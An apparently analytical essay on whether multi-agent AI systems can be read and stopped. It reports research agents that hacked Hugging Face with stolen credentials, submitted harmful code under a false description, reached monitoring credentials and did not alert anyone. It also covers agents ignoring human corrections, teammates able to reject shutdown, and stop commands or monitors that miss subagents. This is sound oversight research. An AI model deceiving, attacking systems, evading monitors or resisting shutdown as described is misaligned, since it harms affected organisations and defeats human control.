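| 5 July | Heavy traffic from agents had brought down the shared service | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service and replaced it, but the leaders in charge did not see the significance of the messages |
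| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual requests involving internal accounts | The next day, investigators linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face |

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, which falls between the last two rows. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

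The three alerts came from a network scan, an outage and some unusual requests, so they depended on what the agents did. None came from the messages the agents had been writing to one another since May. This supports Drexler's proposal to watch which services a system uses, but it is less encouraging for the idea that people will notice trouble because the messages are in English.

The failure in June is more awkward for both sides of the argument. Responders had found the message board despite the number of agents, and they knew roughly what it was for. They did not understand why the messages mattered, and being able to read more of them would not necessarily have helped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several signals that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have prompted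 an earlier response. Premise 3 therefore has to require that someone both reads the messages in time and recognises what they mean. How long it then takes to stop anything is a separate question.

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. Before July, it had focused this monitoring on its own staff's use of coding agents rather than on research runs like this one. OpenAI's claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the company was assessing its own system after it knew what to look for, and the people paged might have misjudged what they saw, as their colleagues did in June.

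Wijk and colleagues had software search the transcripts for any agent that thought of alerting a person. It found between three and six, and none of them did it. Some thought that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. The group lacked the diversity that Drexler relies on to make collusion fragile. Nearly all the agents in the group ran on one of two models from the same company, and more than 90% of those already established on the board joined the attack.

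### What it took to reconstruct the incident

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and used about $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI provided free. METR and OpenAI published their reports on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack, when the work could support only an audit.

Much of the effort went into checking whether the records were complete. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. On their second visit, the investigators took a random sample of messages, tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it, and concluded that they had records of only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated the share at roughly 30%. It then supplied a much broader set. When the investigators traced another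 100 messages, they found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more.

Random sampling is better suited to checking whether records are complete than to finding a rare event. A hundred messages were enough to show that the first set of transcripts was badly incomplete and the last nearly complete. The council could check its own logs the same way, by picking some messages at random each month and checking that it can trace each one to its sender.

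The messages also helped investigators navigate the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which let them follow a piece of work from one agent to another. A single agent's trace of the same length would not have had these links. However, some of the records were unreliable.

The investigators could not read most of the transcripts themselves, so they gave the work to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed their own trees of subagents. This produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which would take a person about 35 hours to read at 500 words a page. The investigators also had trouble reviewing this analysis. They checked what they could, but the reports were often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings. Even so, Wijk and colleagues say that an investigation like this would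 have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help.

### How much routine work people review

An incident this serious attracts outside investigators and a large budget. Everyday work gets much less attention, and some of the best evidence of how much it gets comes from software development. Programmers usually submit their changes as *pull requests*, which someone else can review before the changes become part of a program. The record of a pull request shows whether anyone reviewed it.

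*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traceable AI involvement, and this share hardly changed from early 2024 onwards. The share for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when the analysis weighted contributors appropriately, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the share fell below 30%. However, the share for this category was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic coding tools came into use, so AI probably isn't the whole explanation. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines for every kind of pull request.

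The figures look worse in the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied, where 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Open-source projects vary greatly in how carefully they are run, so this percentage shouldn't be applied to AI companies. But it shows that review can easily lapse even when all the code is available to read.

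*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) provides the best evidence that this may not matter much. It followed 802 developers at a company that had told them to double their output with AI, which they roughly did. Across the company, pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load about doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment. Automated review replaced some human review, and the company kept up mainly by bypassing human reviewers rather than having them work faster.

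The share of changes the company had to undo fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if human review had been catching many serious faults. This is evidence against the view that safety requires a person to read every change, and it suggests that companies can have people review only the changes that most need it.

It is weaker evidence about subagent risk, because developers undo a change when they notice it has broken something, and a forgotten process that answers suppliers may not break anything they would notice. The number of faulty changes also matters more than their share. If a company makes three times as many changes and the same share are faulty, it has three times as many faults to find.

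AI companies face the same problem when they monitor their own agents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors its staff's use of its models. An automated monitor eventually scans roughly half of the text its agents process. A second stage removes false alarms, and researchers then examine about fifty runs a week by hand. Anthropic acknowledges that the monitoring doesn't cover all internal use of agents.

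In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's argument on METR's behalf. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than its safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their judgement is informed, but the review was fairly brief, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the monitors.

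### AI readers for AI workers

Defenders of the argument from legibility can reply that people don't have to do the reading. If a developer can run 781 agents, it can also run monitors to read what they write. Suppose monitoring costs a tenth as much as the work. The developer then pays 10% more whether it has eight agents or eight thousand, and the amount of reading no longer limits the size of the system.

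Anthropic has shown that automated reading is possible on a very large scale. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. The company first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff discovered the set in August while gathering material for METR.

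Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million that had signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Claude read about 1.9% of the transcripts, almost the same fraction as the official's 2% sample. If each incident had appeared in a single transcript, a random 2% sample would have had only about an 8% chance of including any of the four. The scan did far better because it selected transcripts with signs that such an incident would almost certainly leave.

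The earlier search had failed because it did not cover all the relevant transcripts, which is a different problem from failing to understand them. More computing power would not have helped unless someone had also realised that a set was missing. OpenAI's message board presents the same problem, because monitors that read only the official hand-offs would have missed it.

Automated reading also leaves some work for people, and the amount they can do is harder to increase. Suppose monitors flag fifty runs a week, which is as many as the researchers can examine. If the company then runs ten times as many agents, the monitors will flag about 500 unless they become more accurate. The company must then employ more researchers or set the monitors to flag fewer runs, which will make them miss more. An AI reviewer can also add to people's workload. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the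 Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after open-source projects adopted GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, their maintainers had to handle about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests.

A more basic weakness arises when the same model does the work and reviews it. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit harmful code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The instance that reviewed the transcript did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second instance to look again, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

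GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. It also made ordinary mistakes. One instance left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues thought a competent person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

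The sampling formula shows why a shared blind spot matters so much. Suppose there is a probability *q* that the monitor, because of how its developer trained it, fails to recognise a certain kind of trouble wherever it appears. Otherwise it recognises every case that it reads. The chance of detection becomes

(1 − *q*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ]

An AI monitor can read every message, which solves the problem of scale. Then *s* is 1, the part in square brackets is also 1, and the chance of detection reaches its limit of 1 − *q*. If *q* is 0.3, that limit is 70%, whether the trouble appears in one message or in fifty thousand.

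Using a different model as the monitor should help, but that model may be weaker. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents worked on an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another, and a second model tried to detect this from their actions. The second model's accuracy depended on how strong it was compared with the agent. A company whose best model does the work may therefore have to choose between a monitor that is just as capable but shares the agent's blind spots and one that is more independent but easier to fool. It could use both, or use a competitor's model, though it might be reluctant to show a competitor its agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited how much raw reasoning even the METR report could quote.

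The council can't calculate *q* for its own monitor, but it can estimate it roughly by planting problems. Officials could insert an unauthorised quotation form into twenty old traces, mix them with ordinary ones, and count how many the monitor finds. They should make some look approved by another component, because that kind of apparent approval misled GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents must also have no access to the monitor. According to Axios, the agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool.

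## Whether a readable system can be stopped

Suppose the council's monitor works, and an official learns that the cost searcher is sending quotation forms to suppliers in the council's name. The official understands what is wrong, but the searcher is still sending forms. Premise 4 of the argument from legibility is that someone who has read the messages can then stop everything involved. If that premise is false, the council may be able to see the problem growing but not stop it.

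People can read some systems that they can't stop, and stop some that they can't read.

| | People can stop it | People may fail to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| People can read it | A searcher that writes in English and runs on the council's own computer | An inbox process that the trace describes clearly but no stop command reaches |
| People can't read it | A searcher that sends its findings as numbers, on a computer the council can switch off | A supplier's agent that has taken over part of the job, when only the supplier can see its records or turn it off |

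Reid and colleagues describe a case in which people could read everything and still struggled to stop the agents. In AI Village, a public experiment, agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Over four days, four agents spent more than eight hours each looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist, until a person stepped in to end the search. The earlier corrections failed because they were only messages, which the agents could weigh against the file and disregard.

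### How long a stop takes

A complete stop has six stages. Someone has to notice the problem, decide to stop the system, find everything that is running, halt it, confirm that it has halted, and deal with whatever it left half-finished. Until the halt, the agents keep working. If there are *N* agents, each acts once every *s* seconds, and the halt comes *T* seconds after the first sign of trouble, the number of actions in between is

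*N* × *T* / *s*

Fifty agents that each act every 20 seconds take 1,500 actions in ten minutes. Suppose an official needs that long to stop them: three minutes to notice the problem, four to decide what to do, two to find the agents and one to halt them. Deciding in one minute instead of four would prevent 450 actions. Clear messages can shorten the decision because the official doesn't first have to work out what the agents are doing.

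A single agent working at the same pace would take only 30 actions in ten minutes, and would need more than eight hours to take the 1,500 that the group of 50 takes in that time. The group doesn't necessarily do more harm for the same amount of work, but it finishes the work before anyone can react. If only one of the 50 agents has gone wrong, it accounts for 30 of the 1,500 actions, the same number as a single agent working alone.

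Dividing work among agents can make it easier to decide to stop one. An official who suspects the cost searcher can halt it and let the winter searcher finish, so a false alarm disrupts little of the work, whereas interrupting a single agent holds up the whole report. But the official must also have the authority to act. Reid and colleagues recommend that reviewers be able to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw access to tools or switch to manual working, since otherwise they may be able to approve actions but not intervene. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders had found the agents' message board, but on-call staff advised them to let the run continue.

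### Approval before each step

In a gated pipeline, an official doesn't have to race to stop agents that are already working. Each component finishes its part, and the next one starts only after the official approves the hand-off. If the official refuses, the next component has not started, so there is nothing to find or halt. This is the strongest case that dividing a system makes it easier to stop, because hand-offs are natural places to pause.

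An official who spends three minutes approving each of 40 hand-offs adds two hours to the job. That delay may be acceptable for the bus decision, but approving every action would not work for the group of 50 agents, which takes 150 actions a minute. At three minutes per action, the council would need 450 officials approving continuously.

Reid and colleagues suggest letting automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending the rest to people. If only four of the 40 hand-offs lead to anything outside the system, and people review only those, the approvals take 12 minutes instead of two hours. Reid and colleagues also recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer, because repeated requests can lead people to approve without thinking. When requests exceed that maximum, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

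But it is hard to know in advance which four hand-offs matter, since the request that led to the quotation forms looked harmless. Requiring approval before the tool that submits forms can run avoids this problem, but a developer can require the same for a single agent, which also pauses at each tool call. Dividing the system also allows approval at hand-offs, which is useful mainly when the official wants to judge a plan or a finding before other components act on it.

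When a background subagent in Claude Code asks for permission, the prompt names the subagent, according to Anthropic's guide *Create custom subagents*. Pressing Escape refuses that one tool call but leaves the subagent running, so it can try something else. Permission granted for the rest of the session applies to every component, including the main agent, so an official who meant to let only the winter searcher open a website would have let the others open it too. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, an action that needs new approval fails if nobody is there to give it, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, which is a safer default for a job that runs overnight.

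### Finding everything that is running

The official can't halt a process without knowing about it, and current products don't always put everything in one list. Anthropic's Claude Code has one command for seeing separate background sessions and another for listing and stopping background work in the current session. Subagents can start their own subagents, by default up to three layers below the main agent. The display shows them as a tree with a count of each one's descendants, which helps the official see how much a stop has to cover.

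Users may not expect some of these agents. According to OpenAI's June 2026 guide, Codex started subagents only when a user explicitly asked, but by September OpenAI had a setting called Ultra that delegates suitable work without a request. Claude Code has an experimental feature, off by default, that lets a lead agent run a team of longer-lived "teammates". According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a team can form even when the user did not ask for one. If every agent in the list is idle, the idle teammates disappear from view after 30 seconds, but they keep running and will respond to a message.

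Lists can also be wrong about which agents are still running. OpenClaw is an open-source program for running agents. Its *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* explains that a subagent with no recorded end stops counting as active after two hours or after its own time limit plus a short grace period, whichever is longer. This keeps dead processes from building up on the list, but a process that is still running can also drop off, so the list is a poor final check for an official confirming that an old process has ended.

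These lists might all omit the council's inbox process if the cost searcher had set it up on an outside mail service. The best evidence of the process would be the tool call that created it, so a readable trace directly helps the official stop the system by showing where to look. If each component has a separate trace, the official can start with the cost searcher's, because it was the only component that dealt with suppliers. But this depends on a complete record. A process that an agent started through an unrecorded channel would be missing from both the lists and the trace.

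### What a stop command reaches

Reid and colleagues recommend *recursive shutdown*, in which an orchestrator that is shutting down signals its subagents to do the same. Yonadav Shavit and colleagues had set a similar goal in a 2023 OpenAI white paper. Not all current products do this by default.

The most familiar stop control in Claude Code is the Escape key. According to *Claude Code February 2026 Updates* (2026), a developer's blog post, an update limited Escape to the main agent's work so that users could interrupt a conversation without stopping long background jobs. By November, the main agent's subagents ran in the background by default, so pressing Escape may stop the main agent while its subagents continue. Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, a guide to the product's controls, lists a separate shortcut that stops all of a session's background subagents when pressed twice within three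 seconds. That shortcut changed between February and May, which is inconvenient because people may need it in a hurry.

Cognition says the command-line version of Devin also treats foreground and background subagents differently. OpenClaw has several stop commands, which differ in how much they stop.

| Product | What someone does | What happens to the subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Presses Escape | Background subagents keep running |
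| Devin, command-line version | Presses Escape or Ctrl+C | The foreground subagent stops, and the user can stop background ones from a panel |
| OpenClaw | Types "/stop" in the chat | All active subagents below that chat stop, along with their own subagents |
| OpenClaw | Sends an ordinary abort command that names no particular run | The subagents keep running |

OpenAI's guide tells Codex users to stop a subagent by asking Codex to do it, which works only if the model understands the request and chooses the right subagent. The guide does not cover what happens to subagents when a user cancels the main agent.

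Claude Code's teams show why that matters. To end a teammate's work gracefully, the lead agent sends it a shutdown request, which the teammate can accept or reject with an explanation. If it accepts, it first finishes its current model request or tool call, which can take time. In automatic permission mode, another program checks messages between agents, including shutdown requests, and can block them before delivery. Sending a request is useful because a teammate might be halfway through saving a file, but an agent that may refuse to shut down doesn't by itself meet the 2015 corrigibility condition. A person can still stop the teammate directly by selecting it and pressing a key, so the council's officials should learn and use that method.

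Correcting an agent can fail in the same way. In Claude Code, a user can message a running subagent, which reads the message at once. If the subagent is waiting for a command to finish, the command moves to the background and keeps running. An official could tell the cost searcher to stop contacting suppliers, and it could agree while a script it had already started kept submitting forms. Changes to the system's instructions may not reach running agents either. When Anthropic updates its research system, it runs the old and new versions side by side for a while, because an abrupt change could break work in progress.

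### Keeping a stopped system stopped

Developers work hard to make agents survive interruptions. Anthropic's research system can resume from the point where an error occurred, because starting again would be expensive and frustrating for users. The same feature can undo a deliberate stop, since the software that restarts agents may treat a process that an official killed as one that crashed, unless the stop leaves a record that the software checks.

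When the central program that runs OpenClaw's agents restarts, recently interrupted subagents resume automatically, even after a sudden kill that left no shutdown marker. An official who unplugged the council's computer at ten and switched it back on at eleven might find the cost searcher contacting suppliers again. Cancelling the subagent with the official command would have prevented this, so in OpenClaw cutting the power is a less reliable way to stop an agent. OpenClaw does stop reviving a subagent that repeatedly needs recovery within a short period.

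If a user stops a Claude Code subagent directly, the program blocks later messages to it from the main agent and reports that it was cancelled. If the main agent stopped it, a later message can start it again. The official should therefore stop the cost searcher directly, because if the official asks the main agent to do it, the main agent may restart the searcher when it next needs a price.

Software bugs can also restart cancelled work. In July 2026, Anthropic fixed a bug that made background sessions repeat a turn the user had cancelled, and another that could permanently disable the clean-up of orphaned agents. These are ordinary bugs in a product that changes often, and the list of fixes doesn't show how many users they affected. But they resemble what subagent risk describes, and they occurred without any agent resisting.

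To confirm a stop, the official needs more than an acknowledgement of the command. OpenClaw reports an incomplete cancellation as an error and counts how many subagents stopped and how many did not. This is much more useful than a single "stopped" message, which could appear when only 49 of 50 agents have stopped. Watching for activity is a weaker check, because an inbox process that looks for replies once an hour may seem to have stopped for 59 minutes. Anthropic's *Changelog* records an April 2026 change that made Escape cancel scheduled wake-ups in one of Claude Code's repeating modes, so a stop there now covers work that has not yet begun.

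### Work left half-finished

The cost searcher may have sent 12 of 20 forms when the official halts it. Stopping it prevents the other eight, but 12 suppliers still expect an answer. If the searcher had not recorded which suppliers it contacted, someone has to reconstruct the list from its tool calls. The main agent may still be waiting for prices, or may write the report without them and not mention the gap.

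Dividing a system into components creates more of these inconsistencies, because one component can stop while others rely on its work. It can also limit them to certain components. If only the cost searcher can submit forms, the official knows that the other components have submitted none that need withdrawing. Reid and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints during long tasks so that people can return the agents to an earlier state. A checkpoint can restore the council's files, but it cannot remove what suppliers have already received, so the council would still have to write to the 12 suppliers.

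A developer can prepare some of this clean-up in advance. According to *Interrupt Hooks and Task @ Mentions in Codex CLI v0.150.0* (2026), Codex gained a way in August 2026 to run a script automatically whenever a user interrupts the main agent. The script could, for example, save a list of the forms already sent. By design, though, these scripts never run when someone interrupts a subagent. A script that the council's developer wrote to clean up after the cost searcher would therefore not run when the official stopped that searcher.

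Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop procedure that brings them to a halt in a safe state. This duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. An assistant that researches buses would probably not count as high-risk. For a system that does, a button that stops the main agent while its subagents continue would be hard to reconcile with the requirement, even though the article does not mention subagents.

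### Time limits

Developers can also set conditions that stop a system automatically, so that stopping it doesn't depend on someone noticing a problem. For agents that share a store of findings, Anthropic recommends a time limit, a rule that ends the work after several rounds with nothing new, or a designated agent that decides when the answer is good enough. When one agent checks another's work, Anthropic recommends a maximum number of attempts and a fallback, such as passing the task to a person.

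A program outside the agents can enforce the time budget, but the other two conditions are less dependable. The rule about new findings could fail in the council's quotation loop, because every supplier's reply would bring a new price and keep the search going. The designated agent is another model, which may misjudge when to stop.

A time limit has to stop the work itself, though, and some only stop the system from waiting for it. Codex gives each worker in a batch job 30 minutes by default. In Claude Code, a command that reaches its time limit usually continues in the background, according to a later version of Anthropic's guide to the controls. Background commands have no time limit in a session that someone is using on their own computer, but Claude Code does stop them in an unattended session. In OpenClaw, a parent agent that times out leaves its subagents running. Before relying on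 a 20-minute limit, the council should check whether any work continues after it expires.

### A register of agents and permissions that expire

Defenders of the argument from legibility can reply that ordinary engineering can fix these faults. Before any agent starts, a central program would give it an identity and record which agent is starting it. The program would also give it permissions that cover only its job and expire after a few minutes, so the agent would have to renew them while it worked. Every tool would check the permissions before acting. To stop the cost searcher, the official would cancel its entry, and the program would refuse further permissions to it and everything it had started.

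The main advantage of permissions that expire unless renewed is that they don't depend on the agent's cooperation. If the halt command misses an agent, its permissions soon expire and it can no longer do anything outside its own process. With permissions that last five minutes, a missed agent that acts every 20 seconds could take at most 15 more actions. Fifty agents would need only ten renewals a minute, a trivial load for a computer.

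Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent instance an identity, narrowing permissions at each delegation, checking permissions again at every privileged action, limiting each agent's lifespan and capping the number of agents. They add that withdrawing a permission must interrupt a long task already under way, because a check made at the start would not detect a later withdrawal. They think mature standards already provide the technology for linking agents to the people responsible for them.

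Some products already have parts of such a register. OpenAI lets developers cap the number of active subagents across all levels of a tree, so its software must count them. Claude Code normally won't start another subagent when 20 are running, but it doesn't check this limit when resuming a finished one, so the total can exceed 20. The short delays that Aegis added to tool calls suggest that checking permissions at every call is practical.

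This is good evidence that developers can build the parts, but much weaker evidence that the whole system would work. Reid and colleagues offer recommendations, product guides describe intended behaviour, and the Aegis tests did not involve stopping a tree of agents. No published experiment seems to have repeatedly stopped a large group of subagents and counted how many kept running.

Some gaps would remain even if the register worked perfectly. The quotation forms needed no login, so cancelling the searcher's permissions would keep it from using them only if all its web access went through a tool the council controlled. An agent that obtains someone else's password can also act outside the register, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did with stolen credentials. If a supplier's agent has taken over part of the work, the council can cancel only its own side of the exchange.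 Reid and colleagues note more generally that an organisation can no longer control a whole system once its agents share that system with other organisations' agents.

A single agent would benefit from the same controls, because it can also start background commands and keep permissions longer than it needs them. Its register would usually be shorter, so a complete stop would be easier to confirm. Each process in the divided assistant's register would have narrower permissions, so one that escaped the stop could do less. Which advantage matters more depends on what the components are allowed to do, because even one missed process could be expensive if it can sign contracts.

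The council could measure how well its own assistant stops. It could replace the suppliers' websites with copies that send nothing, start the assistant, and have an official stop it at a random moment. The developer would then count the actions the assistant took after the stop command and check again the next day, in case something had restarted. If 100 drills ended with nothing still running, the council could be 95% confident that the true failure rate under those conditions was below about 3%.
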